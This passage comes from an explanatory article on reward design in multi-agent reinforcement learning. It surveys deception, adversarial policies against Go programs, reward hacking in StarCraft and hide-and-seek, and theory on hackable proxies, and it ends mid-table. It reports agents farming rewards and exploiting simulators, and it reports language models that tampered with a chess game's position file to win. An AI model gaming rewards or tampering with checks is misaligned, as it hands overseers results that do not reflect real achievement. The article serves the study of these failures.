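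The agents can't average more than 0.5 against a competent adversary, because the adversary can always pick a landmark at random. They can do better against a naive adversary, such as one that always heads for the landmark with an agent closest to it. If one agent sits on the decoy and the other stops 0.1 short of the target, the adversary goes to the decoy and the agents earn 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. But an adversary that is still learning can discover that the agent near the target always stops short. It will then go to the target, and the agents' reward will fall to −0.1.

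Lowe and colleagues compared two training methods. With the older one, DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), each agent learns separately from its own observations. With their own method, MADDPG, each agent has an extra network during training that estimates future reward from what all the agents observe and do. During play, each agent again has only its own observations. These are the results with two landmarks, where success means getting within a small distance of the target:

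| Agents' training | Adversary's training | Agents succeed | Adversary succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 94.4% | 39.2% |
| MADDPG | DDPG | 92.2% | 16.4% |
| DDPG | MADDPG | 68.9% | 59.0% |
| DDPG | DDPG | 74.7% | 38.6% |

In their results table, Lowe and colleagues define the figure of about 94% as how often an agent reached the target, which it could do without deceiving anybody. In their text, though, they describe it as how often the agents covered both landmarks.

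The adversary's success is a better measure of deception. An adversary that picked a landmark at random and went straight there would succeed half the time. Against DDPG agents, the MADDPG adversary succeeded 59% of the time, so the agents' movements probably gave the target away. Typically one agent headed straight for the target with the adversary behind it, while the other wandered off. Against MADDPG agents, the same kind of adversary succeeded only 39.2% of the time.

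The adversary trained with DDPG succeeded 16.4% of the time, far below what guessing would achieve. This makes its opponents' result less impressive, because the adversary either kept falling for a trick it should have learned to avoid or was bad at reaching any landmark.

All the agents had the same reward, so the penalty alone can't explain why some learned to deceive and others didn't. The difference was larger with four agents and four landmarks, where guessing succeeds 25% of the time. When both sides used MADDPG, the agents reached the target 81.5% of the time and the adversary 28.3%. When both used DDPG, the agents reached it 18.4% of the time and the adversary 35.8%. Lowe and colleagues didn't train agents without the penalty, so the claim that the penalty makes the decoy worthwhile rests on the calculation.

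Ghiya and Sycara (2020), in *Learning Complex Multi-Agent Policies in Presence of an Adversary*, first tried to get deception from the reward alone, but the agents didn't settle on any reasonable behaviour. They then trained the agents to cover all the landmarks before gradually introducing a reward for keeping the adversary away from the target. Their adversary followed the naive rule of heading for whichever landmark had an agent closest to it. As the calculation predicts, the agent assigned to the target learned to stay a little way off it.

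They also raised the weight on deception from 0.1 to 0.4 while lowering the weight on coverage from 0.9 to 0.6, which is roughly like raising λ from 0.11 to 0.67. With two agents, the average number of times the adversary selected the target fell from 19.8 to 11.6, but the number of steps for which the agents closely covered the landmarks fell from 38.5 to 14.4. At the lowest deception weight, the adversary already spent only about two steps per episode near the target, and that barely changed. The heavier penalty therefore greatly reduced the agents' own success while adding little protection. At equal weights, the agents again failed to learn anything reasonable.

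In covert communication, another of Lowe and colleagues' tasks, Alice sends Bob a message, and Eve, who receives the same signal, tries to reconstruct it. Alice and Bob share a random key that Eve doesn't have, and they lose reward when Eve reconstructs the message. Without this penalty, Alice could ignore the key and send the message openly, since Bob would understand it just as well.

There were only two possible messages, so Eve could be right half the time by guessing. When all three trained with MADDPG, Bob was right 96.5% of the time and Eve 52.1%. When Alice and Bob trained with DDPG against a MADDPG Eve, Bob was right 65.3% of the time and Eve 64.3%, so having the key gave Bob almost no advantage.

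Against an Eve that keeps learning, the best Alice can do is reduce her to guessing at chance. If Eve were wrong every time, she could reverse her answers and be right every time. The experiment shows that agents can keep one eavesdropping network from learning which of two messages was sent, which is much weaker than showing that their code is secure.

### Blocking an opponent and taking its tools

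In keep-away, also from Lowe and colleagues, an adversary tries to stop an agent from reaching a target by pushing the agent away and occupying the target. In the two-player version in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for pettingzoo.mpe.simple_push.simple_push*, the adversary's reward is the agent's distance to the target minus the adversary's own distance.

An adversary that sits on the target while the agent is 0.5 units away earns 0.5. If it pushes the agent back another 0.3 units and moves with it, the agent is 0.8 units from the target and the adversary is 0.3 units away, so the adversary still earns 0.5. It gains by taking the agent's place at the target, but not by following the agent to push it farther away. With λ = 2, the same push would raise the adversary's reward from 1 to 1.3.

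In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, gave agents more ways to obstruct each other. They trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. The play area had walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

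An episode lasted 240 steps. During the first 40%, the seekers could not move, which gave the hiders time to prepare, and neither team earned any reward. After that, every hider received +1 at each step if all the hiders were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite, which made the game zero-sum between the teams. Agents earned nothing for touching a box or a ramp.

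At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them. Another 75 million episodes later, the seekers learned to move ramps up to the shelters and climb in. After only 10 million more, the hiders learned to use the preparation time to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there so the seekers couldn't move them.

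Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, use the ramp to climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so an agent could hold the box beneath it and carry it along. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building their shelter, although teams of one or two often ran out of time.

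Agents also found tricks that the researchers did not count among these stages. Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists several from OpenAI's own account of the project:

| Behaviour | What made it possible | What the designers did |
|---|---|---|
| Hiders lock the ramps away | The locking action | Left it in |
| Seekers surf on boxes | Agents can push themselves along without touching the ground | Left it in, and hiders learned to lock the boxes |
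| Hiders take a box and run away endlessly | Open space beyond the play area | Added a penalty of 10 for going too far outside |
| Hiders force ramps out of the play area | Flaws in how the simulator handles contact | Penalised removing objects, in a simpler version of the game |
| Seekers launch themselves into the air off a ramp | Flaws in the simulated physics | No fix described |

Locking the ramps away is a tactic, because it uses an action the designers deliberately provided and would work with real ramps. Running away forever is an exploit, because the hiders stay out of sight by leaving the play area. Forcing ramps out of the area and launching seekers into the air are also exploits, since they depend on errors in the simulator.

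Box surfing is harder to classify, and the reward doesn't help, because seekers get the same reward for spotting a hider however they got there. Baker and colleagues treat surfing as one of six stages of strategy, which makes sense if the purpose is to see how far competition can drive learning. In their closing discussion, however, they list it among the unwanted behaviours that better environments should prevent. That is also reasonable for teaching skills for the physical world, where nobody can push themselves along in mid-air.

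Baker and colleagues retrained hide-and-seek agents on five other tasks to test how well the agents' skills carried over. The agents did slightly better than two comparison groups on three of the tasks. On a fourth, building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch, even though the task resembles what hiders do. The researchers suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game to be easily reused.

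In a variant of the game, the three hiders' only reward was the negative of the two seekers' reward. Fifty pieces of food lay scattered across the middle of the area, and the seekers earned 3 points for each piece that either of them collected. Only the hiders could move for the first 100 of 200 steps, and they could not move for the last 60. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible.

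The hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and boxed them in. Two hiders did the pushing while the third followed at a distance, ready to close the trap with a box. The researchers had added a small penalty for hiders that came too close to the walls after the preparation time. When they removed it, the hiders learned the trap twice as fast, and one of them stayed inside with the seekers. When they applied it for the whole episode, the hiders still built the trap, but they stayed near the middle and pushed the seekers with a long box.

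This satisfies a designer who only wants the food to survive, but not one who also wants the seekers to be free to move around, because the reward doesn't include the seekers' freedom to move.

In a different variant, hiders kept the usual hide-and-seek reward and earned extra for eating food while out of sight. They built their forts around the food. Comparing this variant with the protection game can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the layout. Agents may look after food when they earn something from it, and attack their opponents when they earn only from the opponents' failure. But the food in the protection game also covered a much larger area, which made a fort around it harder to build. In a third variant, where food reappeared in different places, hiders ignored it once the area it could appear in grew too large.

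An agent can also interfere with an opponent's body. Dharna and colleagues describe a system called PAIRED, in which one agent set the conditions of a simulated robotics task for two others and was rewarded with the difference between their scores. The designers wanted it to find tasks that were hard but that one of the two could still do. When the first agent could change the resistance of a joint during an episode, it appeared to tell the other two apart. It applied stronger forces to the agent whose score counted against it and made the task easier for the other. The researchers never fully worked out how it distinguished them.

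*When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies an adversary that can remove some of a player's available actions in small poker games. In one run of Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, the player's reward fell from −0.16 before the attack to about −0.3 within 2,000 episodes. It then moved between −0.2 and −0.4 for the next 13,000, with no trend towards recovery. In one run of Leduc poker, a slightly larger game, the reward fell from 0.13 to −1.0 over 10,000 episodes. These are single runs, but they suggest that removing actions differs from deception, because a player can learn to see through a bluff with more training, but training can't restore an action that the adversary has removed.

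### Exploiting a fixed opponent

An opponent that has stopped learning can't correct its mistakes, so an agent can base its whole policy on them. To make agents less dependent on one opponent's weaknesses, Lowe and colleagues trained several policies for each agent and picked one at random for each episode. In the physical deception task, an adversary trained this way stayed on the target for an average of 5.55 frames against agents with a single policy each, compared with 4.25 for a single-policy adversary. When the agents also used several policies, the multi-policy adversary's average fell to 4.44.

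Researchers who want to attack a trained agent fit the attacker to one victim. In *Adversarial Policies*, Adam Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated humanoid robots that had learned by self-play. In one game, the victim has to get past a blocker and cross a finish line. The attacker never stood up, but it won 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for an ordinary blocker.

The attacker succeeded by lying in positions that disrupted the victim's behaviour. When the researchers hid the attacker's position from the victim's network, the victim did much better against it. The victim's observations of the attacker were therefore helping the attacker to win. If the attacker had been winning by physically blocking the way, hiding its position should have helped it.

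The bystanders that Peng and colleagues trained in StarCraft had even less need to play well. At each step, they were rewarded for two things that could make the victims fail, which were damage to the victims and delays in the victims' task. The attacks became more effective as the researchers added bystanders or made the victims' task harder.

Go is a tougher test because the victims are stronger than any human player. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, published in 2023, describes attacks on KataGo, a leading Go program. The attackers could make only the moves available to any player, but during training they could query KataGo's network.

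*Champion Model Is No Go*, a news summary of the work, explains how the training differed from self-play. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. To plan ahead, it used its own network to predict its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. Once it was winning half its games, the researchers replaced that copy with a version that had trained for longer.

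The attacker's goal was to win, the same as KataGo's. What made this attacker different was that it had to beat only one opponent.

#### The dispute over scoring

One attack depended on how computers score Go. The attacker secured one corner and left scattered stones in the much larger area KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, and the game ended. Human players would normally agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them, which would give KataGo an easy win. But the researchers used Tromp–Taylor rules, a standard choice in computer Go, which leave every remaining stone on the board. KataGo got no points for territory that still had the attacker's stones in it, so it lost.

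Critics objected that KataGo had won by any human standard and lost on a technicality. The researchers could reply that they had set it to play by rules under which passing was a serious mistake. Both descriptions are accurate. The attack shows that KataGo could mishandle a scoring rule, but it doesn't show a weakness in how it fights for territory.

The researchers answered the objection by patching KataGo and then training an attacker against the patched program. Their website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the hard-coded patch, which stops KataGo from passing while it still has legal moves outside its own territory.

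This attacker found a different weakness. It sets up a group of stones and gets KataGo to form a large ring around it. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it, because KataGo doesn't defend it in time. This also wins under human rules.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports that the attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. It still won most of them when KataGo's search examined 10 million positions per move. But amateur human players can easily beat the attacker. It wins almost entirely by provoking mistakes that a human beginner might not make.

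#### Attempts to repair KataGo

The cyclic attack, as the researchers call it, also works against other strong programs, including Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and FineArt, which suggests a shared cause. A reader commenting on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a post about the attack, suggested that the cause might be the convolutional network, a design that processes the board through small overlapping patches and so might have trouble recognising a large ring.

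To test whether convolutions explain the vulnerability, the researchers trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a design that doesn't rely on them. *Adversarial policies in Go* estimates that the program is just below superhuman when it examines 32,768 positions per move. The program lost to the original attack when it searched little, and to a retrained attack when it searched much more. Convolutions therefore can't be the whole explanation.

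*Beyond the Board*, the researchers' article on these defences, raises self-play as another possible cause, alongside the dynamics of Go itself. A program that trains against copies of itself mostly sees positions those copies would produce. If the copies never try to build a ring and surround it, they don't need to learn how to defend one.

KataGo's developers tried to fill this gap by adding positions from the attack to its training. At first this seemed to work. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a network released in May 2023 beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games without search. The researchers then retrained the attacker against a stronger network from December 2023. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the new attacker won 65% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move and 27% when it examined 65,536. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, also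 beat the December network himself when it played without search.

The retraining also revealed a new weakness. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones in what the researchers call the gift attack. *Beyond the Board* (2024) explains that KataGo then tries to recapture but can't, because a rule forbids repeating an earlier board position. The attacker uses the extra turn to rescue a group that had looked lost.

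The researchers also repeated the process, alternately training an attacker to find weaknesses and KataGo to fix them. The resulting program resisted the original cyclic attack, but a new variant, trained with 26% as much computing power as the program, beat it in 90% of games. Another variant, trained with only 5% as much, won 81% of games, although it became less effective when the program searched more. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports another new attack on this program, which gets it to build a large ring with weak connections and then threatens to cut them.

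The same summary reports one encouraging result, that KataGo can learn to resist any attack that stays the same. But the attacker can train again after KataGo has stopped training. Like the naive adversary in the deception task, KataGo then follows a fixed rule while its opponent looks for a case where that rule fails.

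## How do agents collect the reward without winning as intended?

The attackers in the Go experiments had to finish with the higher score, even if critics disliked how they did it. An agent that also earns reward for events during a game, such as damaging an enemy, may not need to win. Other agents win in ways that don't require the skill the designer wanted them to learn.

Both problems came up while researchers were developing the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) describes 22 scenarios, ranging from three marines on each side to six fighters against 24. Each unit on one side is a separate learning agent that sees only its surroundings, while the game's hand-written AI controls the enemy. A battle ends when one side has no units left or time runs out,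 and running out of time counts as a defeat for the agents. The researchers judge the agents by the share of battles they win.

### Letting the enemy recover

Some StarCraft units have shields, which absorb damage before the unit loses health and recover if nobody hits the unit for a while. The SMAC designers rewarded agents for any loss of enemy health or shields. In an account he wrote for Dharna and colleagues, Mikayel Samvelyan recalls that agents passed up chances to kill shielded enemies. Instead, they repeatedly let the shields recover and shot them down again.

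The account gives no win rates, so it doesn't show how many battles the agents lost because of this. But SMAC's usual reward values show when the trick is worthwhile: 1 for each point of damage, 10 for each enemy killed and 200 for winning, before the code scales the total down. These values are still standard. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both use 10 for a kill and 200 for a win.

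Suppose the last enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shields, and cannot shoot back. Killing it earns 150 + 10 + 200 = 360. If the agents first shoot down its shields and let them regrow, they earn another 50. Without discounting, every extra cycle raises the agents' return, provided they still kill the enemy before time runs out.

Discounting reduces the value of rewards that arrive later. At γ = 0.99, if the shields take ten steps to regrow, one extra cycle brings the total to 50 + 0.99¹⁰ × 360, or about 376, which is more than the 360 from killing the enemy at once. If they take 20 steps, the total is only about 344, so the agents should kill the enemy at once. The break-even point is about 15 steps. Whether farming raises the total therefore depends partly on two things that a designer would not find in the list of rewards: how fast shields regrow, which is a rule of the game, and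 the discount factor, which is a setting of the learning algorithm.

The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that also awards points for hitting targets along the course. Dharna and colleagues retell how an agent trained on the game's score found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. The agent caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

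### What each reward setting encourages

SMAC has several reward settings. The simplest gives +1 for a win and −1 for a defeat. A more detailed one can count damage dealt and received, units killed and lost, and the final result. The `reward_only_positive` option leaves out the penalties for the agents' own losses. *UneVEn* (2020), a paper on training agents to cooperate, kept those penalties and used them at two weights.

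SMAC is unusual in making the penalty weight, λ, explicit. If success means damaging and killing the other side's units, the positive-only option sets λ to 0, and *UneVEn* uses two weights, λ = 0.5 and λ = 1.

| Setting | What the agents earn | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Result only | +1 for a win, −1 for a defeat | Any route to a win, whoever does the fighting |
| Positive terms only (λ = 0) | Damage dealt, kills and a win bonus | Farming shields, and sacrificing units when that doesn't endanger the win |
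| Own losses at half weight (λ = 0.5) | The same, minus half the agents' losses | Exchanges in which the agents lose up to twice what the enemy loses |
| Own losses at full weight (λ = 1) | The same, minus all the agents' losses | Exchanges only when the enemy loses more |

The last column follows from the formulas and ignores the win bonus, which can make even a costly exchange worthwhile.

The positive-only option can also reward agents when an enemy's shields regrow. The code adds up the enemy's losses in each step and takes the absolute value. If an enemy regains 5 points of shields while nobody hits it, its loss is −5, and the agents receive +5. Shooting down 50 points of shields and letting them regrow would then earn 100 instead of 50. *SMAClite* (2023), a lighter reimplementation of the benchmark, reports a related problem. The default reward is scaled so that a perfect battle should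 earn 20, but agents can earn more because health and shields regenerate.

The version with penalties keeps the minus sign, so agents lose 50 points when the shields regrow and the cycle earns nothing before discounting. A researcher who switched from one version to the other and saw the farming stop could easily attribute the change to the penalty for the agents' own losses rather than to the minus sign.

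Penalties can also discourage the teamwork that agents need to win. *UneVEn* warns that weighting both sides' losses equally makes a team more prone to "relative overgeneralisation", in which agents avoid an action that works only when their teammates join in. In the paper's example, two hunters can each move left, move right or try to catch their prey. They earn r if both try to catch it, but lose p if only one does.

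At the start of training, a hunter's partner chooses at random. If r is the reward for catching the prey together and p is the penalty for trying alone, trying to catch it is worth r/3 − 2p/3 on average. Moving is worth −p/3, because the partner may try alone. Trying to catch the prey therefore looks worse than moving when p is greater than r. In a harder version, where three hunters had to act together, a standard learning method began to fail when the penalty was between 0.4% and 0.8% of the reward. A StarCraft unit that charges before its teammates are ready faces a similar problem. But *UneVEn* also cites earlier work in which the version with penalties improved performance, so penalties could help or hurt.

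A student course project, *MiniHedgemony Asymmetric Reward Structures in Self Play Wargames*, tried similar penalties with learning agents on both sides. Making agents more averse to losses, or penalizing them for acting, reduced exploration and made more games run out of time. In several failed runs, both sides learned to protect their scores instead of fighting.

Two agents can do this only if the game isn't zero-sum, because in a zero-sum game one side's gain is the other's loss. If each side loses twice as much from being hit as it gains from hitting, an even exchange leaves both worse off. The same reasoning explains why Pong players should stop serving at λ = 2. One student project is weak evidence, but its result matches the formula's prediction.

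An agent can also earn reward without winning because it never discovers how to win. In the SMAC scenario corridor, six fighters face 24 enemies and need to defend a narrow passage to avoid being surrounded. Samvelyan and colleagues found that agents trained with each of three methods settled for damaging enemies in the open. The strongest method, QMIX, had a median win rate of 0% over 12 runs, although its best run reached 75%.

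Agents that lose this way can still earn a fairly high reward, since the kill bonuses for 20 of the 24 enemies add up to as much as the bonus for winning. But this isn't reward hacking like the shield farming, because winning would have earned the agents more. Samvelyan and colleagues blamed the defeats on a lack of directed exploration, and the best run shows that agents could learn to win with the same reward.

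### Handing the battle to the game's own AI

Agents can also exploit a reward given only for the result. In another account for Dharna and colleagues, Jakob Foerster describes the SMAC team's early experiments without the step-by-step rewards. The agents' rewards went up, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When they watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training program controlled them. StarCraft's built-in AI then took control and was good enough to win.

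The reward was accurate because the agents' side really had won. Someone who only wanted to win the battle might call it sensible to hand over control, as a novice might to a better player. But the researchers wanted agents that could control the units themselves, and the reward didn't depend on who was in control. Pommerman's reward had the same gap, since agents got credit when opponents blew themselves up.

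The researchers closed the loophole by changing what happened at the boundary. Samvelyan and colleagues describe another measure, meant to keep the game's AI from acting for the agents. In the ordinary game, an idle unit fights back without orders when attacked. They turned this off for the agents' units so that an agent that did nothing would not get credit for the automatic response.

### A task designer that treated two learners differently

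Rewards based on someone else's failure can go wrong even when nobody is trying to win a battle. PAIRED, the system in which a task designer seemed to hinder one agent and help another, comes from Michael Dennis and colleagues (2020). They wanted to make one of the two agents, the protagonist, good at a wide range of tasks. The other is called the antagonist, and the task designer is called the adversary. The adversary earns:

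reward = antagonist's score − protagonist's score

This has the form of a relative reward with λ = 1, except that the adversary is rewarded for another agent's score instead of its own. The antagonist tries to widen the gap, while the protagonist tries to close it.

The gap stands in for regret, which is the difference between the best possible score on a task and the learner's score. The best possible score is usually unknown, so PAIRED uses the antagonist's score instead. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the adversary gets no reward when both agents succeed or both fail. It gets a reward of 1 when only the antagonist succeeds, which suggests that the task is possible but the protagonist hasn't learned it yet. If the adversary were rewarded only for the protagonist's failure, it could design impossible tasks.

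All of this assumes both agents face the same task. In the robotics experiment, the adversary could treat the two agents differently during an episode, so it could widen the gap without finding a useful task. It seems to have done this, and training in that setting didn't work.

It is less clear how the adversary told the two agents apart. Dharna and colleagues suggest the agents may have started to move differently from each other, so the adversary could recognise each one from the positions it got into. The antagonist might even have learned to return to positions the adversary would recognise.

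Dharna and colleagues title the story "PAIRED Agents Learned to Collude", which goes beyond this evidence. The adversary could have learned to recognise the antagonist without any help from it. To show collusion, the researchers would need to find that the antagonist changed its behaviour to become easier to recognise.

### When is a proxy reward safe to optimise?

In each of these cases, researchers discovered the problem after training. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse and colleagues asked whether a designer could rule out such problems in advance by choosing an unhackable proxy, one that never gives the worse of two policies a higher score.

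They proved that this condition is very hard to meet. If an agent can choose any policy, including randomised ones, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true objective does, unless the proxy or the true objective gives every policy the same score.

The proof uses the fact that an agent's expected return is a weighted sum, in which each reward is multiplied by how often the agent collects it, with later occasions counting for less. If the proxy and the true objective weigh events differently, some small change in how often those events happen will raise one total and lower the other. An agent that is free to adjust its probabilities can make that change.

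In the duel with three policies, suppose the proxy gives no weight to the opponent's hits (λ = 0) and the true objective gives them half weight (λ = 0.5). Both rank attack first, caution second and withdrawal last, so the proxy is unhackable when these are the only policies.

Now suppose the agent can attack in 40% of its duels and withdraw from the rest. Attacking hits the opponent 60% of the time and gets the agent hit 50% of the time, so the mixture gives 24% and 20%:

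| Policy | Proxy (λ = 0) | True objective (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Attack in 40% of duels | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Caution | 0.20 | 0.175 |
| Withdrawal | 0 | 0 |

An agent that moved from caution to the mixture would raise its proxy reward from 0.20 to 0.24 while its true score fell from 0.175 to 0.14. The proxy is now hackable, so a rising reward no longer proves that the agent is getting better at what the designer wants. But a hackable proxy doesn't guarantee a bad result. An agent that kept raising its proxy reward would end up attacking every time, which is also the best policy by the true objective.

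Skalse and colleagues also showed that the condition is easier to meet when the agent has only a finite list of policies. With the three policies in the duel, for example, the proxy was unhackable even though it ignored the opponent's hits. This result helps little with neural networks, which can represent an enormous number of policies and usually choose actions at random according to learned probabilities.

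The theorem covers one agent in an unchanging environment. It also applies to a two-player game if the opponent's policy is fixed. If the opponent is learning, a policy has no single score to rank. A proxy might rank two policies correctly at first and wrongly after the opponent has learned to exploit one of them.

Games with one winner and no draws are a partial exception. Without discounting, all values of λ rank the policies in these games the same way, so a designer who chooses the wrong λ still gets an unhackable proxy. This no longer holds if the designer adds a reward for something other than the result, such as damage.

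### Do more capable agents hack more?

Skalse and colleagues' theorem shows when hacking is possible, but not when an agent will do it. Pan and colleagues studied that question in 2022 by training agents with flawed rewards in four simulated settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar management and an Atari shooting game. They varied the agents' capability, for example through the size of their neural networks, how long they trained and how precisely they could act. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward but did worse on the true objective.

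In some cases the decline was sudden. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars where a side road joined a motorway. The designers wanted shorter journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Agents with smaller networks learned to help traffic merge. Agents with networks above a certain size learned to stop their cars on the side road, which let motorway traffic go faster but left the cars behind stuck. A designer who tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning of this.

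Each of these experiments trained one system without a learning opponent, so they don't show whether competition makes sudden failures more likely. Hide-and-seek gives some reason to suspect it could, since the seekers discovered box surfing only after the hiders had blocked their easier routes. But nobody has compared equally capable agents, given the same flawed reward, with and without a learning opponent.

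Dharna and colleagues describe a more recent case supporting Pan and colleagues' finding. Researchers trained an agent to play NetHack, a dungeon game, using extra rewards based on a language model's judgement of what looked like progress. The task was to find a character called the Oracle several levels down, which earlier agents had rarely managed. The new agent succeeded 40% of the time without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a monster that made it hallucinate, so the creatures around it kept changing appearance. It then waited until one looked like the Oracle, which the scoring code counted as success. The researchers think their agent found the trick because it explored more effectively than earlier ones.

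A case from Minecraft suggests the opposite. An agent found a glitch in the recipe menu that put a crafting table in its inventory without crafting it. The agent received the reward for making the table, but the table was useless, so the agent couldn't make the tools that would have earned more reward later. An agent that had first trained on the opening minutes of human games avoided this problem. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent that knows how to use the real item will abandon the glitch because it earns less total reward.

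The two cases differ in which route earns more reward. Finding the real Oracle earned no more than the hallucinated one and was much harder, so a better agent had no reason to give up the trick. The real crafting table, however, led to further rewards. A more capable agent should get better at finding whichever route earns more. In the shield example, the route that earns more changes at about 15 steps.

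Singha (2026) proposes making agents respond less to rewards that look unreliable. The method trains several networks to estimate future reward and collects several ratings of each action. It gives the reward less weight where the networks or the ratings disagree. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents than nine comparison methods, in simple grid worlds and simulated robotics. The experiments used simulated human raters and had no opponents.

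The method also assumes that rewards are most likely to be wrong where the networks disagree most. It would not help much with the StarCraft shields, because after enough training every network should correctly predict that farming them earns reward.

### Winning outside the game

In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported that some language models cheated when asked to beat a strong chess engine. These were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before acting, and they could run commands on the computer that hosted the game. They sometimes tampered with the game instead of trying to win with legal moves, for example by changing the file that recorded the position of the pieces.

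The models were following an instruction to win. Palisade didn't train them with a reward for beating this engine or a penalty for losing to it, so the study provides no evidence about the effect of λ. It does show that a system following an instruction, much like an agent trained on a reward, can produce the recorded result without the achievement it was supposed to represent. Developers had trained such models with reinforcement learning on other tasks, but the study can't show whether that training caused the cheating.

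An agent can get around a game's rules without access to files. Dharna and colleagues describe one that trained in a neural network's imitation of the shooting game Doom, where it had to survive monsters that threw fireballs. It learned to move in ways that disrupted the network generating the monsters, so that they never fired, and it could make fireballs disappear as they formed. No such moves exist in the real game, and the researchers warned that policies of this sort fail there.

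### A classification of the failures

Dharna and colleagues sort such cases by whether the reward or the environment was at fault, and admit that the line is fuzzy. They file the StarCraft agents that left the controlled area under environment flaws because the researchers repaired the boundary. Had the researchers penalised the agents for leaving instead, the same behaviour would have counted as a reward flaw. Sorting the cases by how the agent obtained its reward avoids this problem, and it also suggests how a designer could test for each kind:

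| Failure | Examples | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent farms an event that can happen repeatedly | StarCraft shields, CoastRunners targets | Check whether reward rises while the win rate doesn't |
| The agent gets credit for a success with another cause | StarCraft's built-in AI, accidental deaths in Pommerman, unequal tasks in PAIRED | Replace the agent with one that does nothing, or give both learners identical conditions |
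| The agent obtains the result outside the game | Chess tampering, the imitation of Doom | Replay the agent's moves in a clean copy of the real game |

The test for farming would miss the agent that exploited the built-in AI, because its win rate rose along with its reward. Replaying the game would not help with Pommerman, because the opponents' deaths were real and within the rules. Some cases are hard to classify, such as a seeker that surfs on a box. It catches the hider within the simulator's rules, but would fail the last test if the designer intended the game to have realistic physics.

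Using λ to increase the penalty for the agents' own losses can discourage farming if the enemy shoots back while its shields regrow. But it doesn't help establish who caused a success, because the code subtracts the same amount for a defeat no matter who was in control.

A larger penalty λ for the opponent's success can strengthen the incentive to tamper. Suppose an agent wins 10% of its games by playing honestly and 50% by tampering, and loses the rest. Tampering raises its average reward by 0.4 × (1 + λ), which is 0.4 at λ = 0 and 0.8 at λ = 1. Deducting 0.6 for each tampering attempt would deter the agent at λ = 0, but at λ = 1 it would still gain by tampering.

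## How can step-by-step rewards be added without changing what counts as winning?

The StarCraft agents that farmed shields were exploiting rewards that their designers had added to help them learn. Such rewards count towards the agent's return, so they can outweigh the reward for winning. Researchers have tried to avoid this by subtracting the opponent's reward, rewarding progress in a form that cancels out, removing the extra rewards during training, and choosing the rewards that lead to the most wins.

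### Why a win alone teaches so little

OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, beat the world champions in April 2019. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each defend a base, and a team wins by destroying the enemy's main building. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each hero acts roughly 20,000 times (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). If the only reward is for winning, the learning algorithm has to determine which of those actions contributed to the win.

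Discounting makes it harder to add step-by-step rewards without changing what counts as winning. In one comparison, the agents with step-by-step rewards had a horizon of 180 seconds, so a reward lost almost two-thirds of its remaining value with every three minutes of delay, and a win 45 minutes away was worth less than a millionth of its full value. For the agents that learned only from wins and losses, the researchers lengthened the horizon to about an hour, so a win 20,000 actions away kept about 45% of its value.

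A beginner may also never win. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated humanoids to wrestle and play football. A humanoid that moves at random falls over within a few steps, so it has almost no chance of scoring a goal by accident.

Agents can sometimes learn from the result alone. OpenAI (2018) trained an agent this way in a one-against-one version of Dota 2. Training was about ten times slower than with step-by-step rewards, and the agent reached a TrueSkill rating of 70, roughly semi-professional level, compared with 90 for the best agent trained with those rewards. In a later experiment with full teams, the agents reached 155, well above a hand-written program's 100. They played the opening less effectively but learned to coordinate fights towards the end of the game.

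In capture the flag, by contrast, agents learned nothing from the result alone, as Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) report in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*. Draws may be part of the reason. Two teams that can't yet carry a flag home will usually draw, and a draw was worth 0, whereas in a game without draws, one of two beginners always wins, however badly they play.

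### Subtracting the enemy team's reward

OpenAI built its Dota 2 reward mostly from figures that human players watch, such as money, kills and deaths. It published the weights in 2018, and the 2019 paper gives a later version. These are some of them, before any subtraction:

| Event | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
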